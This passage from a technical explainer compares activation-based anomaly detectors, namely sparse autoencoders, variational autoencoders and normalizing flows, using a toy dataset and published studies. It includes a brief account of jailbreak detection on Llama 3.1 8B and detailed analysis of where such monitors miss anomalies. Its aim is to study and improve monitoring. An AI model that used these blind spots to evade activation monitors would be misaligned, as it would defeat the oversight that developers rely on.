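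Counting active features doesn't help when *k* = 1, because the encoder never activates a second one. The designer's choice of *k* determines whether the evidence of an anomaly appears in the residual (a tight limit) or in the latents (a loose one). In a real network, the true number of active features is unknown and probably varies from token to token.

### Why directions give an unbounded region

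B escapes because the autoencoder treats features as directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, contrast two kinds of dictionary. In the usual kind, each entry is a direction and each latent can take any non-negative value, so the possible reconstructions form a cone. If the cone contains *ĥ*, it also contains 10*ĥ* and 1,000*ĥ*. In the other kind, each entry is a point and the latents are weights that sum to one, as in the memory autoencoder of Gong and colleagues, so the reconstructions stay within the convex hull of the points, which is bounded.

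Limiting how many features can be active at once divides the cone into many smaller cones, one for each permitted set of active features. The detector accepts any activation within √*t* of one of these cones. For example, one TopK SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 latents, of which 64 may be active, which allows roughly 10²¹⁹ sets. The encoder will not reach all of them, but the prior limits only how many features can occur together, so it doesn't favour the combinations that occur in the trusted set.

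SpaDE, which Hindupur and colleagues designed to relax the assumptions of the standard encoders, also treats features as points. It measures an activation's distance to each learned prototype and converts these distances into sparse weights that sum to one. If its prototypes lay inside the two groups of the toy data, it would flag B, as the memory autoencoder does.

A dictionary of points suits activations that contain one concept at a time. Suppose an activation is the sum of one of seven day features and one of twelve month features, each at a fixed size. A dictionary of directions needs 19 entries, but a dictionary of points may need 84, because each point has to represent a complete combination of day and month. Bhalla and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the points lie close to the combined data and away from the separate concepts. In their tests, SpaDE explained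 about 62 per cent of the variance of Llama's activations, compared with 84 to 96 per cent for SAEs with directions, so its bounded region may leave out too much of what is normal to be useful.

The cone's lack of bounds is also less of a problem when the SAE is imperfect. In a TopK SAE without biases, multiplying an activation by ten multiplies the latents, the reconstruction and the residual by ten, so the squared error grows a hundredfold. A detector that uses the absolute error can flag a greatly enlarged activation even though its direction is normal. Dividing the error by the activation's squared length cancels this growth, so a detector that does this can't detect the enlargement. Neither detector flags B, because the toy SAE reconstructs its direction exactly.

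An SAE-based detector can also miss anomalies when features are curved. Bhalla and colleagues found that activations for the days of the week lie around a circle, and those for years along a helix. An SAE can rebuild a circle from a few directions that span its plane, but the same directions can also rebuild points well inside or outside the circle. It can also use different latents for different arcs. The SAEs trained on Llama did something in between, spreading each curve over many partly redundant latents.

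Some direct evidence indicates that a sum of known features need not be a normal activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compared real activations with artificial ones assembled from SAE latents. Real activations are surrounded by plateaus, neighbourhoods in which small changes hardly affect the network's output. The artificial activations lacked these plateaus even when their latents had realistic statistical and geometric properties. GPT-2 therefore responded differently to the artificial activations, although they were sums of dictionary directions, which an SAE's prior allows.

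### Can a dictionary reveal a feature it does not contain?

The basic objection to SAE detectors is that a dictionary contains only features from its training data. If an anomaly involves a new feature, a latent could represent that feature only if the anomaly were already in the training data. The usual reply is that the missing feature shows up in the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE cannot rebuild, as with A in the toy data.

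A large dictionary could in principle reconstruct a new direction by combining old ones, so that the detector treats it as normal. For a random new direction in 4,096 dimensions, a rough calculation suggests that the 64 best matches from a dictionary of 65,536 random directions would account for only about a fifth of its squared length. However, real anomalies are not random directions and may share much of their content with familiar inputs.

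The new feature must also stand out from the residual that normal activations already have. Suppose an SAE normally leaves 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, as several SAEs trained on Llama activations do. A new feature that makes up 5 per cent of an activation would add about 4 percentage points to the residual. Whether a threshold can detect that increase depends on how much the residual varies across normal activations.

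The reply also assumes that the dictionary contains the normal features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. Three SAE variants, including JumpReLU and BatchTopK, explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, recovered only three features. Ordinary TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features in this simple setting but only 43 per cent in another, where the other three variants recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned the right features, and a detector that relies on the wrong ones may accept the wrong combinations as normal.

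Like an SAE, a dense autoencoder leaves new directions in its residual, and it is simpler to train. If the detector uses the sparse latents only to compute a reconstruction, they add nothing for A, since PCA with two components and the SAE both give an error of 4. The sparse prior does make a difference for C and D, but only under a tight limit.

Unlike a dense model, an SAE also has latents that someone can examine one by one. A developer could train the SAE on both trusted and untrusted inputs, so that an anomalous feature gets its own latent, and then use the trusted inputs to find which latents normally fire. This answers the original objection, but it works only if the anomaly is common enough in the untrusted data to get a latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* attributes the poor recovery in its harder setting to a bias towards the most frequent features.

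### What SAE residuals contain on ordinary inputs

Sparse autoencoders leave sizeable, systematic residuals even on ordinary activations, which is a problem for detectors that rely on the residual. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes these errors as persistent and poorly understood, and cites a finding that replacing activations with their reconstructions can harm a model as much as cutting its training compute to 10 per cent.

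Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at what these errors consist of. They used published JumpReLU and TopK SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted a linear map from each activation to its residual, which splits the residual in two:

*h* − *ĥ* = linear error + nonlinear error.

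The linear error is the part the map predicts, and the nonlinear error is the rest. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the residual. A linear prediction of the residual's squared length explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in that squared length in most settings, though less in the first and last few layers.

In the middle layers, at a fixed number of active latents, larger SAEs improved mainly by reducing the linear error, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant over a wide range of dictionary sizes. Engels and colleagues infer that the features an SAE has yet to learn are mostly in the linear error. When they trained new SAEs on each kind of error separately, the one for the nonlinear error reconstructed its data less well and produced latents that were harder to interpret. Choosing better latent values for each input,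 instead of using the encoder's, reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, and using the outputs of SAEs on earlier layers reduced it more.

So a large residual may mean only that the token is hard to reconstruct, not that the SAE lacks a feature. Larger SAEs had their biggest errors on largely the same tokens as smaller ones, so using a larger SAE will not remove these false alarms. SAEs also reconstruct early tokens more easily, which is why Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text. A single threshold for all positions would be too lenient on early tokens or too strict on later ones. A detector could instead compare each error with the error a linear model predicts from that activation. This would remove much of the ordinary variation, though an anomaly might also shift the prediction.

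Wes Gurnee reported in 2024, as Engels and colleagues recount, that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction harmed a language model's predictions more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. If so, the residual contains information that the network uses, and it matters more than its length alone would indicate.

Later work suggests that random steps were too weak a comparison. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a random step goes mostly in directions where they hardly vary. According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies found that the gap disappears when the comparison step points along the difference between two real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) rescaled SAE errors to many lengths and found that errors from ordinary SAEs had nearly the same effect as random steps with the covariance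 of real activations.

End-to-end SAEs, a newer type trained to preserve the network's output, did not fit this pattern. Their errors had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect grew rapidly. They generally have a large reconstruction error even on normal inputs, which makes them a poor choice for a detector that measures residuals.

For the larger SAEs on Gemma and Llama, Engels and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear errors each raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. This counts against one part being unusually harmful, but the test differs from Gurnee's. On balance, the gap Gurnee found in ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 seems to result from the baseline, but this is less settled for newer SAEs.

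### Counting the features

If the residual is so noisy, the latents may make a better signal. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two in what they call an energy score,

*F*(*h*) = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²/*e* + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ log((1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ),

where *e* is the median error on the SAE's training data and *p*ᵢ is the share of training activations on which latent *i* is active. The second term adds up the active features, giving more weight to strong ones and rare ones. They use only SAEs with the ReLU penalty, because TopK would fix the count in advance.

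In the toy data, each feature is active half the time, so log((1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ) is zero and the second term disappears for all five points. The score is more useful with rarer features. If there were ten features, each active on a tenth of the normal activations and never with another, each would have a weight of log 9, or about 2.2, and a typical normal activation would score 11. C would score 22 and B 110, so the score would catch B's extreme size, which the residual misses. D would score 11, the same as a normal activation, because its two features at half strength add up to one at full strength. Counting the active features instead would catch D but miss B.

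Suresh and colleagues tested the energy score on a small GPT-2 that they had trained on simple stories without spelling mistakes, so any typo was new to it. When every word contained a typo, the number of different features active over a text rose by nearly 30 per cent. With typos in half the words, the mean energy score rose by only 8 per cent, from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text.

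The score seems to measure something different from older methods. On texts with typos in a fifth of the words, its correlation with the Mahalanobis distance was below 0.09 in absolute value. Fine-tuning on the texts it ranked highest also made the model more robust than fine-tuning on texts selected by the Mahalanobis distance. These results suggest that the two scores could complement each other, though neither result is a detection rate.

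They also examined jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, on Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 100 features that correlated most with jailbreak success, an average of 10.2 were active on successful jailbreaks and 5.3 on failed ones. Selecting features by their correlation with success makes some gap almost inevitable. Successful jailbreaks also had more active features overall, which is more informative.

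The number of active features depends heavily on the dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if all activations lie on a single line, infinitely many TopK SAEs with *k* of at least two reconstruct them perfectly. Two of these SAEs can use active directions that are almost perpendicular. The SAEs in the proof also use two latents for every activation when one would be enough, so "two active features" has no fixed meaning across dictionaries. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that individual features vary between training runs, but they argue that the space the features span does not, and they report that their scores were stable across random starting points.

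Normal activations contain frequently active features as well as a few rare ones. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on 10 to 50 per cent of ordinary tokens. To test whether training had produced these latents by accident, the researchers removed the directions they cover from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. Almost no frequently active latents appeared in the new SAE, but they did appear when the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer latents.

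Some of these latents track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others relate to how uncertain the model is about the next word. Many come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a latent can't be negative and so can represent only one direction along a line. In the energy score, a latent that fires on half of all tokens has a weight of zero, compared with 6.9 for one that fires on one token in a thousand. An anomaly that appears only in the frequent latents would hardly change the second term.

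### Comparing patterns of features

The best detection results so far come from asking which features are active, and how strongly relative to one another. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call their method SAID. It monitors an image classifier as follows:

1. Train a TopK SAE on each of several layers, using images from the classifier's own training set.
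2. Record the average latent vector of each class at each layer.
3. For a new image, take the class that the classifier predicts and compute the cosine similarity between the image's latent vector and that class's average.
4. Average the similarities over the layers and flag the image if the result is low.

SAID uses the reconstruction only to train the SAE, then discards the decoder and never computes a residual. In the toy data with *k* = 2, the latent vectors of C and D have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to either group's average, while normal activations score almost exactly 1, so SAID would flag C and D. It would miss B, which scores 1 because cosine similarity ignores size. It would also miss A, which scores 1 because its abnormal component lies outside the dictionary. That component would have been in the residual, so a loose residual detector catches A, though it misses the other three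 points.

Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the normal data and eight other image sets as anomalies. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, SAID's average AUROC was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven baselines, the Mahalanobis distance. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of normal images, SAID missed 26.4 per cent of the anomalies and the best baseline missed 33.9 per cent. On ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, SAID's average AUROC was 0.896, close to the best baseline's 0.893, and that baseline missed slightly fewer anomalies.

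Much of the gain on the transformer came from three image sets that look nothing like ImageNet: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and medical images of COVID-19 patients. Without them, SAID averaged 0.889 and the best baseline 0.875. On the hardest set, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's, SAID tied with the best baseline at 0.726.

SAID's results also depend partly on the intermediate layers. Adding them to the final layer improved SAID on every image set, particularly on textures and corrupted photographs, which stood out more clearly in earlier layers. A nearest-neighbour detector on raw activations improved even more with the extra layers but still performed worse than SAID.

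*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) comes closer to isolating what the sparse latents contribute, because it uses a single SAE on the transformer's final summary of the image. Its score compares how the image divides its total activation among the predicted class's strongest features with how images of that class normally do. Over five of the same image sets, the score's average AUROC was 0.873, just below 0.876 for a refined Mahalanobis distance. With 95 per cent of normal images accepted, it missed the fewest anomalies, 41.0 per cent against 43.4. On another type of transformer, it did worse on both measures. So at a single layer, sparse latents performed about as well as a good dense statistic.

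Oh and colleagues also found that an image from outside the training classes activated the main features of whichever class the classifier assigned it to, but more weakly and more evenly than a real member of that class did. It hardly activated the features of other classes. This is evidence that an anomaly can be detectable in a dictionary's activations even when the dictionary has no latent for it. Their score and SAID's both discard the overall strength of activation, even though it was one of the differences Oh and colleagues observed.

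Neither study compares its method with a dense autoencoder, so it is still unclear whether sparsity is worth the added effort. Both methods also need a predicted class to compare against, which a language model does not provide. They deal with unfamiliar images rather than familiar-looking inputs that trigger a different computation.

SAID also allows far more than a few features at a time. In the later layers of the transformer, it uses *k* = 384 active latents for an activation with 768 coordinates, and accuracy kept improving as *k* rose to about 448. Karmacharya and colleagues suggest that too few features cannot distinguish 1,000 classes. With so high a *k*, a detector that measured the residual could reconstruct many abnormal combinations, so a value that suits SAID's score may be quite wrong for a residual score.

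## Variational autoencoders: normal means cheap to encode

PCA and sparse autoencoders provide two kinds of evidence, the residual and the latents, but no rule for weighing one against the other. A variational autoencoder (VAE) provides this rule through its training objective, which measures the information needed to describe an activation. This is the information needed to specify the latents plus the information needed to correct the reconstruction they produce. An activation counts as normal if the total is small.

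### The evidence lower bound

A VAE models how activations arise. The latents *z* come from a fixed prior *p*(*z*), nearly always a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The decoder turns them into a point *f*(*z*), and adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each coordinate gives the activation *h*. The density *p*(*h*) is then an average over all possible latents, which requires too much computation when the decoder is a neural network. To avoid averaging over all latents, the encoder maps each activation to a Gaussian *q*(*z*|*h*) over the latents likely to have produced it, with a mean *m*ᵢ and a variance *s*ᵢ² for each latent.

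By Bayes' rule, *p*(*h*) = *p*(*h*|*z*)*p*(*z*)/*p*(*z*|*h*) for every *z*. Taking logarithms and averaging over latents drawn from *q* gives

log *p*(*h*) = E_q[log *p*(*h*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*h*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) + KL(*q*(*z*|*h*) ‖ *p*(*z*|*h*)).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the log ratio between two distributions. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The last term measures how far the encoder's proposal is from the true distribution of the latents. It is hard to compute but can't be negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound on log *p*(*h*), the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Training maximises the average ELBO over the trusted set, and a detector can use the negative ELBO as its score. For an activation with *n* coordinates, this is

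E_q‖*h* − *f*(*z*)‖²/(2σ²) + ½ Σᵢ (*m*ᵢ² + *s*ᵢ² − 1 − log *s*ᵢ²) + (*n*/2) log(2πσ²).

The first term, the reconstruction error, rises when an activation contains something the decoder can't produce. The second, the KL penalty, rises when a latent's mean is far from zero (as with a familiar feature at extreme size) or when the encoder has to specify a latent very precisely. The third is the same for every activation.

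The noise variance σ² sets the relative weight of the first two terms. Moving a latent's mean from 0 to 1 adds half a nat (a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits), and so does a squared error of σ². A squared error of 4 therefore adds 200 nats if σ² is 0.01, but only 2 nats if σ² is 1.

Scoring by the negative ELBO also limits the volume of activations accepted as normal, which is infinite for PCA's slab and the tubes of a sparse autoencoder. Because the ELBO never exceeds log *p*(*h*), an activation with a score of at most *t* has a density of at least e⁻ᵗ. The total probability is one, so these activations occupy a volume of at most eᵗ. Encoding an unfamiliar activation badly can only raise its score. However, the limit on volume does not determine where the accepted activations lie.

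### A linear VAE is a single Gaussian

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, worked out what a VAE learns when its decoder is linear, *f*(*z*) = *Wz* + μ. The activation is then a sum of independent Gaussians, so its distribution is also Gaussian:

*p*(*h*) = N(μ, *WW*ᵀ + σ²*I*).

This is the probabilistic form of PCA. At its best fit, the columns of *W* are the leading principal directions, each scaled by √(λⱼ − σ²). Here λⱼ is the variance in that direction, and σ² is the average variance of the discarded directions. Lucas and colleagues prove that the linear VAE has the same optimum. The true distribution of the latents is Gaussian, so the encoder can match it exactly and the bound becomes an equality. The result also holds for a nonlinear encoder, as long as the decoder stays linear.

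With two latents, one direction of the toy data is left over, so σ² equals the variance in that direction, 0.01, and the model's covariance equals that of the data. The negative ELBO is then half the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant. The table splits that squared distance into the parts from the reconstruction term and the KL penalty.

| Point | What is abnormal about it | Reconstruction part | Latent part | Squared distance |
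|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 0, 2) | a new direction | 400 | 0.96 | 401 |
| B (50, 0, 0) | a known feature at extreme size | 39 | 2,042 | 2,081 |
| C (5, 5, 0) | known features in an unseen combination | 0.5 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| D (2.5, 2.5, 0) | the gap between two normal groups | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E (5, 0, 0) | only the computation behind it | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Average normal activation | nothing | 1.02 | 1.98 | 3 |

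These totals are the squared one-cloud Mahalanobis distances, so the full score flags A, B and C and again ranks D as the most normal activation.

Scoring by reconstruction error alone would miss C, whose error is below the normal average. It would still catch B, which PCA with two components reconstructed perfectly, because the KL penalty makes the encoder pull every latent slightly towards zero, and B is far enough out for this to cause a noticeable error. But the pull is weak in directions with high variance. With the threshold set to give one false alarm in 100, an activation could move about 93 standard deviations along the first principal direction before its reconstruction error exceeded the threshold.

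A score based only on the latents has the opposite weakness. *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* (2020) argues for a score that uses only the encoder, as simpler and more efficient than reconstruction error. In the toy data, the latent part of A's score is below the normal average, so a detector that used only that part would miss A.

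### Unused latents

The results in the table hold only if σ² has the right value. Lucas and colleagues point out that many public implementations fix it at 1. A linear VAE uses a latent only for a direction whose variance exceeds σ². The second principal direction of the toy data has a variance of 0.51, so with σ² = 1 the model treats variation along it as noise and leaves the second latent unused, which is called posterior collapse. A's squared distance then drops from 401 to 5.0, and about one in 100 normal activations scores higher.

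Lucas and colleagues found the same dependence in nonlinear VAEs. They trained models with 200 latents on MNIST and counted a latent as collapsed if its KL penalty was below 0.01 for at least 99 per cent of inputs. With σ² fixed at 10, 90 per cent of the latents collapsed, compared with 27 per cent at 1 and none at 0.01. Learning σ² together with the weights improved the fit, but collapse still depended on the starting value, with 74 per cent of latents collapsing when σ² started at 10 and 23 per cent when it started at 0.01.

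A very small fixed σ² is not a safe default either. It makes the reconstruction term so large that the KL penalty has little effect, which brings back most of the problems of scoring by reconstruction alone.

### The reconstruction probability, and how VAEs compare

The best-known VAE detector leaves out the KL penalty. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, draw several sets of latents *z*⁽¹⁾, …, *z*⁽ᴸ⁾ from the encoder's Gaussian and estimate

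E_q[log *p*(*h*|*z*)] ≈ (1/*L*) Σₗ log *p*(*h*|*z*⁽ˡ⁾).

An and Cho call this the reconstruction probability and flag inputs when it is low. Their decoder outputs a variance as well as a mean for each coordinate, so an error counts for less where normal data vary a lot. Drawing several samples also lets the score reflect the encoder's uncertainty, which they expect to be greater for anomalies.

They also argue that a threshold is easier to choose for a probability, since 1 per cent always means the same thing. This doesn't hold for continuous data such as activations, where the score is a log density. A log density changes with the units of measurement and can be positive, so the threshold still has to come from trusted examples.

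An and Cho tested the method on MNIST, treating one digit at a time as the anomaly. Averaged over the ten digits, the AUROC was 0.731 for the VAE, 0.685 for a denoising autoencoder and 0.588 for PCA. When the digit 1 was the anomaly, the VAE scored 0.136, about as badly as the plain autoencoder Yoon and colleagues tested, apparently for the same reason.

When trained only on records of normal network traffic, the VAE scored 0.795 on denial-of-service attacks and the autoencoder scored 0.727, but their scores were within 0.005 of each other on the other three kinds of attack. When the training data also included those three kinds, PCA detected denial-of-service attacks better than the VAE, with a score of 0.785 compared to 0.744.

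A broader comparison suggests that much of a VAE's advantage comes from tuning. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2018), in *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?*, ran six detectors on 35 non-image data sets. For the VAE, they used reconstruction error as the anomaly score and tuned σ², the number of latents and the number of layers. The simplest competitor, *k* nearest neighbours, scores a point by its average distance to the *k* closest training examples.

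When the researchers used the test labels to help choose each detector's settings, the VAE had an average rank of 2.07 (1 is best), the plain autoencoder 3.47 and nearest neighbours 3.94. They then simulated a more realistic case, in which the training set contains a few anomalies and someone can check only the 1 per cent of examples that look most suspicious. Nearest neighbours ranked best at 2.14, ahead of the VAE at 2.93 and the autoencoder at 3.13. Ranks had to differ by about 1.27 to be statistically significant, so the VAE's lead in the first case is significant, but its deficit in the second could be chance. Nearest neighbours took 0.15 seconds to fit, and the VAE took about 18 minutes.

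Neither comparison tests a score that includes the KL penalty, although *Anomaly scores for generative models* (2019) points out that using reconstruction error is justified only if anomalies lie off the manifold.

In *Improving Variational Autoencoders for New Physics Detection at the LHC*, Jawahar, Aarrestad and colleagues (2021) compared the two terms as anomaly scores on simulated particle collisions, using VAEs trained with different weights on the KL penalty. The KL penalty worked best as a score when it was also the entire training objective, so the model learned only to match the latents of normal collisions to the prior. Reconstruction error worked best when the objective weighted both terms equally. These two detectors performed about equally well, and both scores worked less well when the KL penalty had negligible weight in training. Jawahar and colleagues did not test the sum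 of the two terms because they expected little gain and would have had to tune another weight.

### Nonlinear decoders and the wrong prior

D scores so well in the toy example because the prior has the wrong shape. The linear encoder places the two groups of normal activations near −0.98 and 0.98 on the first latent, each with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Combined, the two groups match the prior's mean and variance, but the prior is highest at 0, where there are no normal activations.

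A nonlinear decoder can correct for this by mapping only a thin slice of the latent space to the gap. D then gets a high KL penalty even though its latent is close to zero, because the encoder has to specify that latent very precisely. The penalty increases with precision through the term −log *s*ᵢ², which in the linear model is the same for every activation.

However, this protection grows slowly. Suppose a decoder with one latent follows both groups exactly and maps 4 per cent of the prior's probability to a straight crossing through D. The density at D is then about 34 times lower than at the centre of a group, but about 7 per cent of normal activations have an even lower density. To flag D at a threshold that also flags 1 in 100 normal activations, the decoder would have to reduce the crossing's share of the probability to about 0.4 per cent, which requires a slope ten times as steep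 along the crossing.

Jawahar and colleagues changed the prior instead. They observe that a VAE can reconstruct its data well even when its latents don't follow the Gaussian, and that a heavier KL penalty makes the latents fit the Gaussian better but makes reconstruction worse. They inserted normalizing flows, which are invertible layers, between the sampled latents and the decoder, so that training could reshape the Gaussian into a more suitable distribution. This improved detection overall. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, their best model detected a median of 72 per cent of the anomalies across the different kinds of simulated new physics.

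### When most of the score measures something shared

A sum over many ordinary coordinates can also hide a few unusual ones. If a VAE fits a single Gaussian to activations with 4,096 coordinates, the squared distance of a normal activation averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90. An anomaly that is ten standard deviations from the mean in one direction adds only about 100.

Similarly, several kinds of generative image model assign higher likelihood to certain abnormal images than to normal ones. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) attribute this to low-level features, such as edges, that normal and abnormal images share. They trained one VAE on pictures of clothing and another on handwritten digits. Given the same images, the two networks computed strongly correlated features in their early layers and less correlated ones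 in later layers. The clothing model also reconstructed digits surprisingly well.

Both were hierarchical VAEs, which arrange their latents in layers *z*₁, …, *z*_L. The top layer's prior is fixed, and each lower layer's prior depends on the layer above. The lower layers usually contain far more latents, so they contribute most of the KL penalty, but the features that separate clothes from digits tend to be near the top.

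Havtorn and colleagues therefore compute a second bound, ℒ^{>k}. The encoder sets only the latents above layer *k*, and the lowest *k* layers come from their priors, given those higher latents. The score is the difference between the two bounds,

LLR^{>k} = ELBO − ℒ^{>k}.

The difference score measures how much the description lengthens when the model must predict the low-level details from the high-level ones. With *k* = 1, the description of a clothing image lengthened from 0.420 to 0.476 bits per pixel, and that of a digit from 0.317 to 0.601. Digits had shorter descriptions than clothes under the ordinary ELBO, so the ELBO's AUROC was 0.268. The difference score reached 0.964, and 0.984 with a tighter estimate of the first bound.

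A model trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs and tested on images of house numbers reached a best AUROC of 0.891. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses class labels, had reached 0.991 on the same task in earlier work. Havtorn and colleagues picked the value of *k* that gave the highest AUROC on each set of anomalies, which a real user couldn't do. For practical use, they suggest computing the score for every *k* and flagging an input that looks unusual at any value of *k*. They expect the method to fail when an anomaly differs from normal data only in its low-level statistics.

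Some normal inputs also take more information to encode than others. Matsubara, Hama and colleagues (2018) found in *Deep Generative Model using Unregularized Score for Anomaly Detection with Heterogeneous Complexity* that probabilistic models overlook small anomalies in simply shaped objects, because complex normal objects already receive low likelihoods. A likelihood threshold low enough to accept the complex normal objects also accepts simple objects with small anomalies.

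### Fitting VAEs to language model activations

Language model activations pose a further difficulty because different inputs use different features. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why an ordinary VAE adapts poorly to this. When an input doesn't need a latent, the encoder fills that latent with random noise from the prior, which adds nothing to the KL penalty. The decoder has to ignore the noise, and the simplest way is to set its weights for that latent to zero, which disables the latent for every other input too. Training therefore favours one fixed set of active latents for all inputs.

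Lu and colleagues showed this on artificial data drawn from three flat, four-dimensional surfaces. The VAE used 13 latents for every point, close to the 12 dimensions of the three surfaces combined. A VAE detector on such data would be prone to the join blindness that Yamaç and colleagues describe in linear models, because its decoder can mix features from different groups. The KL term would still penalize extreme latents, but not the mixing itself.

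They then fitted several models to about 2.1 million 512-dimensional activations from a Pythia language model. The VAE had a reconstruction error of 48.0 and used 87.9 latents on average, while a TopK sparse autoencoder had an error of 45.1 with 30 latents. Their variant, VAEase, multiplies each latent by one minus its standard deviation before decoding. This removes the noise from latents that an input doesn't use, but leaves them available for other inputs. VAEase had an error of 39.5 with 22.5 latents. On the three artificial surfaces, it used 5, 4 and 4 latents.

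VAEase could detect anomalies better than the plain VAE. An active latent adds more to the score than an inactive one, so an activation that needed an unusual number of active latents would score higher. But Lu and colleagues did not test it on anomalies.

Adding a variational penalty to a standard sparse autoencoder has worked less well. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, added one to a TopK autoencoder on a one-layer language model. The usual public implementation fixes the encoder's variance at 1 and never samples, so the KL penalty reduces to half the sum of the squared latents, and the model is an ordinary TopK autoencoder with a penalty on large latents.

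When Baker and Li used a learned variance and sampled the latents, the share of variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.329. Removing the KL penalty recovered only 3.9 per cent of that drop, so the sampling noise caused nearly all of it. The noise enters before TopK chooses which latents to keep, and it was at least 80 times larger than the typical gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped. In one trained model, two passes over the same token selected sets of latents that overlapped barely more than random sets would. A detector built on this model would have to find anomalies in a residual that contains most of the variance of normal activations, and it could give the same activation different scores on different passes.

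*APT-LLM* (2025) fits both plain and variational autoencoders to language model embeddings to detect prolonged, targeted cyberattacks. The anomalies are in the activity that the embeddings represent, and the language model's own computation may be entirely normal.

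## Flows and diffusion models: normal means probable

A variational autoencoder provides only a lower bound on an activation's density, and the bound is loose wherever the encoder infers the latents poorly. Normalizing flows compute the density exactly, and diffusion models approximate it closely. Both assume that normal activations are probable and anomalies are improbable, rather than that normal activations lie on a flat surface or use only a few features. This assumption has failed badly on images, although it seems to be the right one for a detector, and researchers disagree about why.

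### Exact density from an invertible function

A normalizing flow is an invertible function that turns an activation *h* into a latent vector *z* with the same number of coordinates. Training adjusts the function until the latents of the trusted set follow a fixed distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of *h* then follows from the change-of-variables formula,

log *p*(*h*) = log *p*_Z(*z*) + log |det(∂*z*/∂*h*)|.

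Here *p*_Z is the Gaussian density of the latent, and the determinant measures how much the function expands volume near *h*. If the function expands a small region tenfold, the same probability is spread over ten times the volume in latent space, so the density at *h* is ten times the density at *z*.

Running the function backwards returns *h* exactly, whether or not *h* is normal, so the residual is always zero. A flow can therefore detect anomalies only through its density, which cannot be high everywhere because the total probability must equal one.

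A general determinant is expensive for an activation with thousands of coordinates, so designers build flows from layers that make it cheap. The affine coupling layer, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examine in detail, splits its input into two parts, *a* and *b*. It leaves *a* alone and uses it to shift and rescale *b*:

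*a*′ = *a*

*b*′ = (*b* + *c*(*a*)) × exp(*g*(*a*))

A neural network computes the shift *c* and the log-scale *g* from *a*. Because *a* passes through unchanged, we can recompute *c* and *g* from the output and undo the step. The log-determinant is the sum of the entries of *g*(*a*). A full flow stacks many such layers and changes which coordinates pass through unchanged and which are transformed.

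In the toy data, let *a* be the first coordinate and *b* the second. When *a* is near 5, the first feature is on and *b* is noise with standard deviation 0.1, so the layer should use a shift of 0 and multiply by 10. When *a* is near 0, the second feature is on, so the layer should shift by −5 and leave the scale unchanged. In both cases, this one layer produces an output *b*′ that follows a standard Gaussian. For C, where both features are on, the layer maps the second coordinate to 50, which is fifty standard deviations from the mean.

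The table gives −log *p* for the five test points under the true density of the toy data.

| Point | What is abnormal about it | −log *p* |
|---|---|---|
| A (5, 0, 2) | a new direction | 198.9 |
| B (50, 0, 0) | a known feature at extreme size | 1,001.3 |
| C (5, 5, 0) | known features in an unseen combination | 1,248.2 |
| D (2.5, 2.5, 0) | the gap between two normal groups | 313.8 |
| E (5, 0, 0) | only the computation behind it | −1.2 |
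| Average normal activation | nothing | 0.4 |

A threshold of 4.5 gives one false alarm in 100 and flags A, B, C and D by a wide margin. In the earlier tables, no detector that worked without labelled groups did this with a single score. But these values come from a perfect model, and a real flow has to learn them.

### The bridge between two groups

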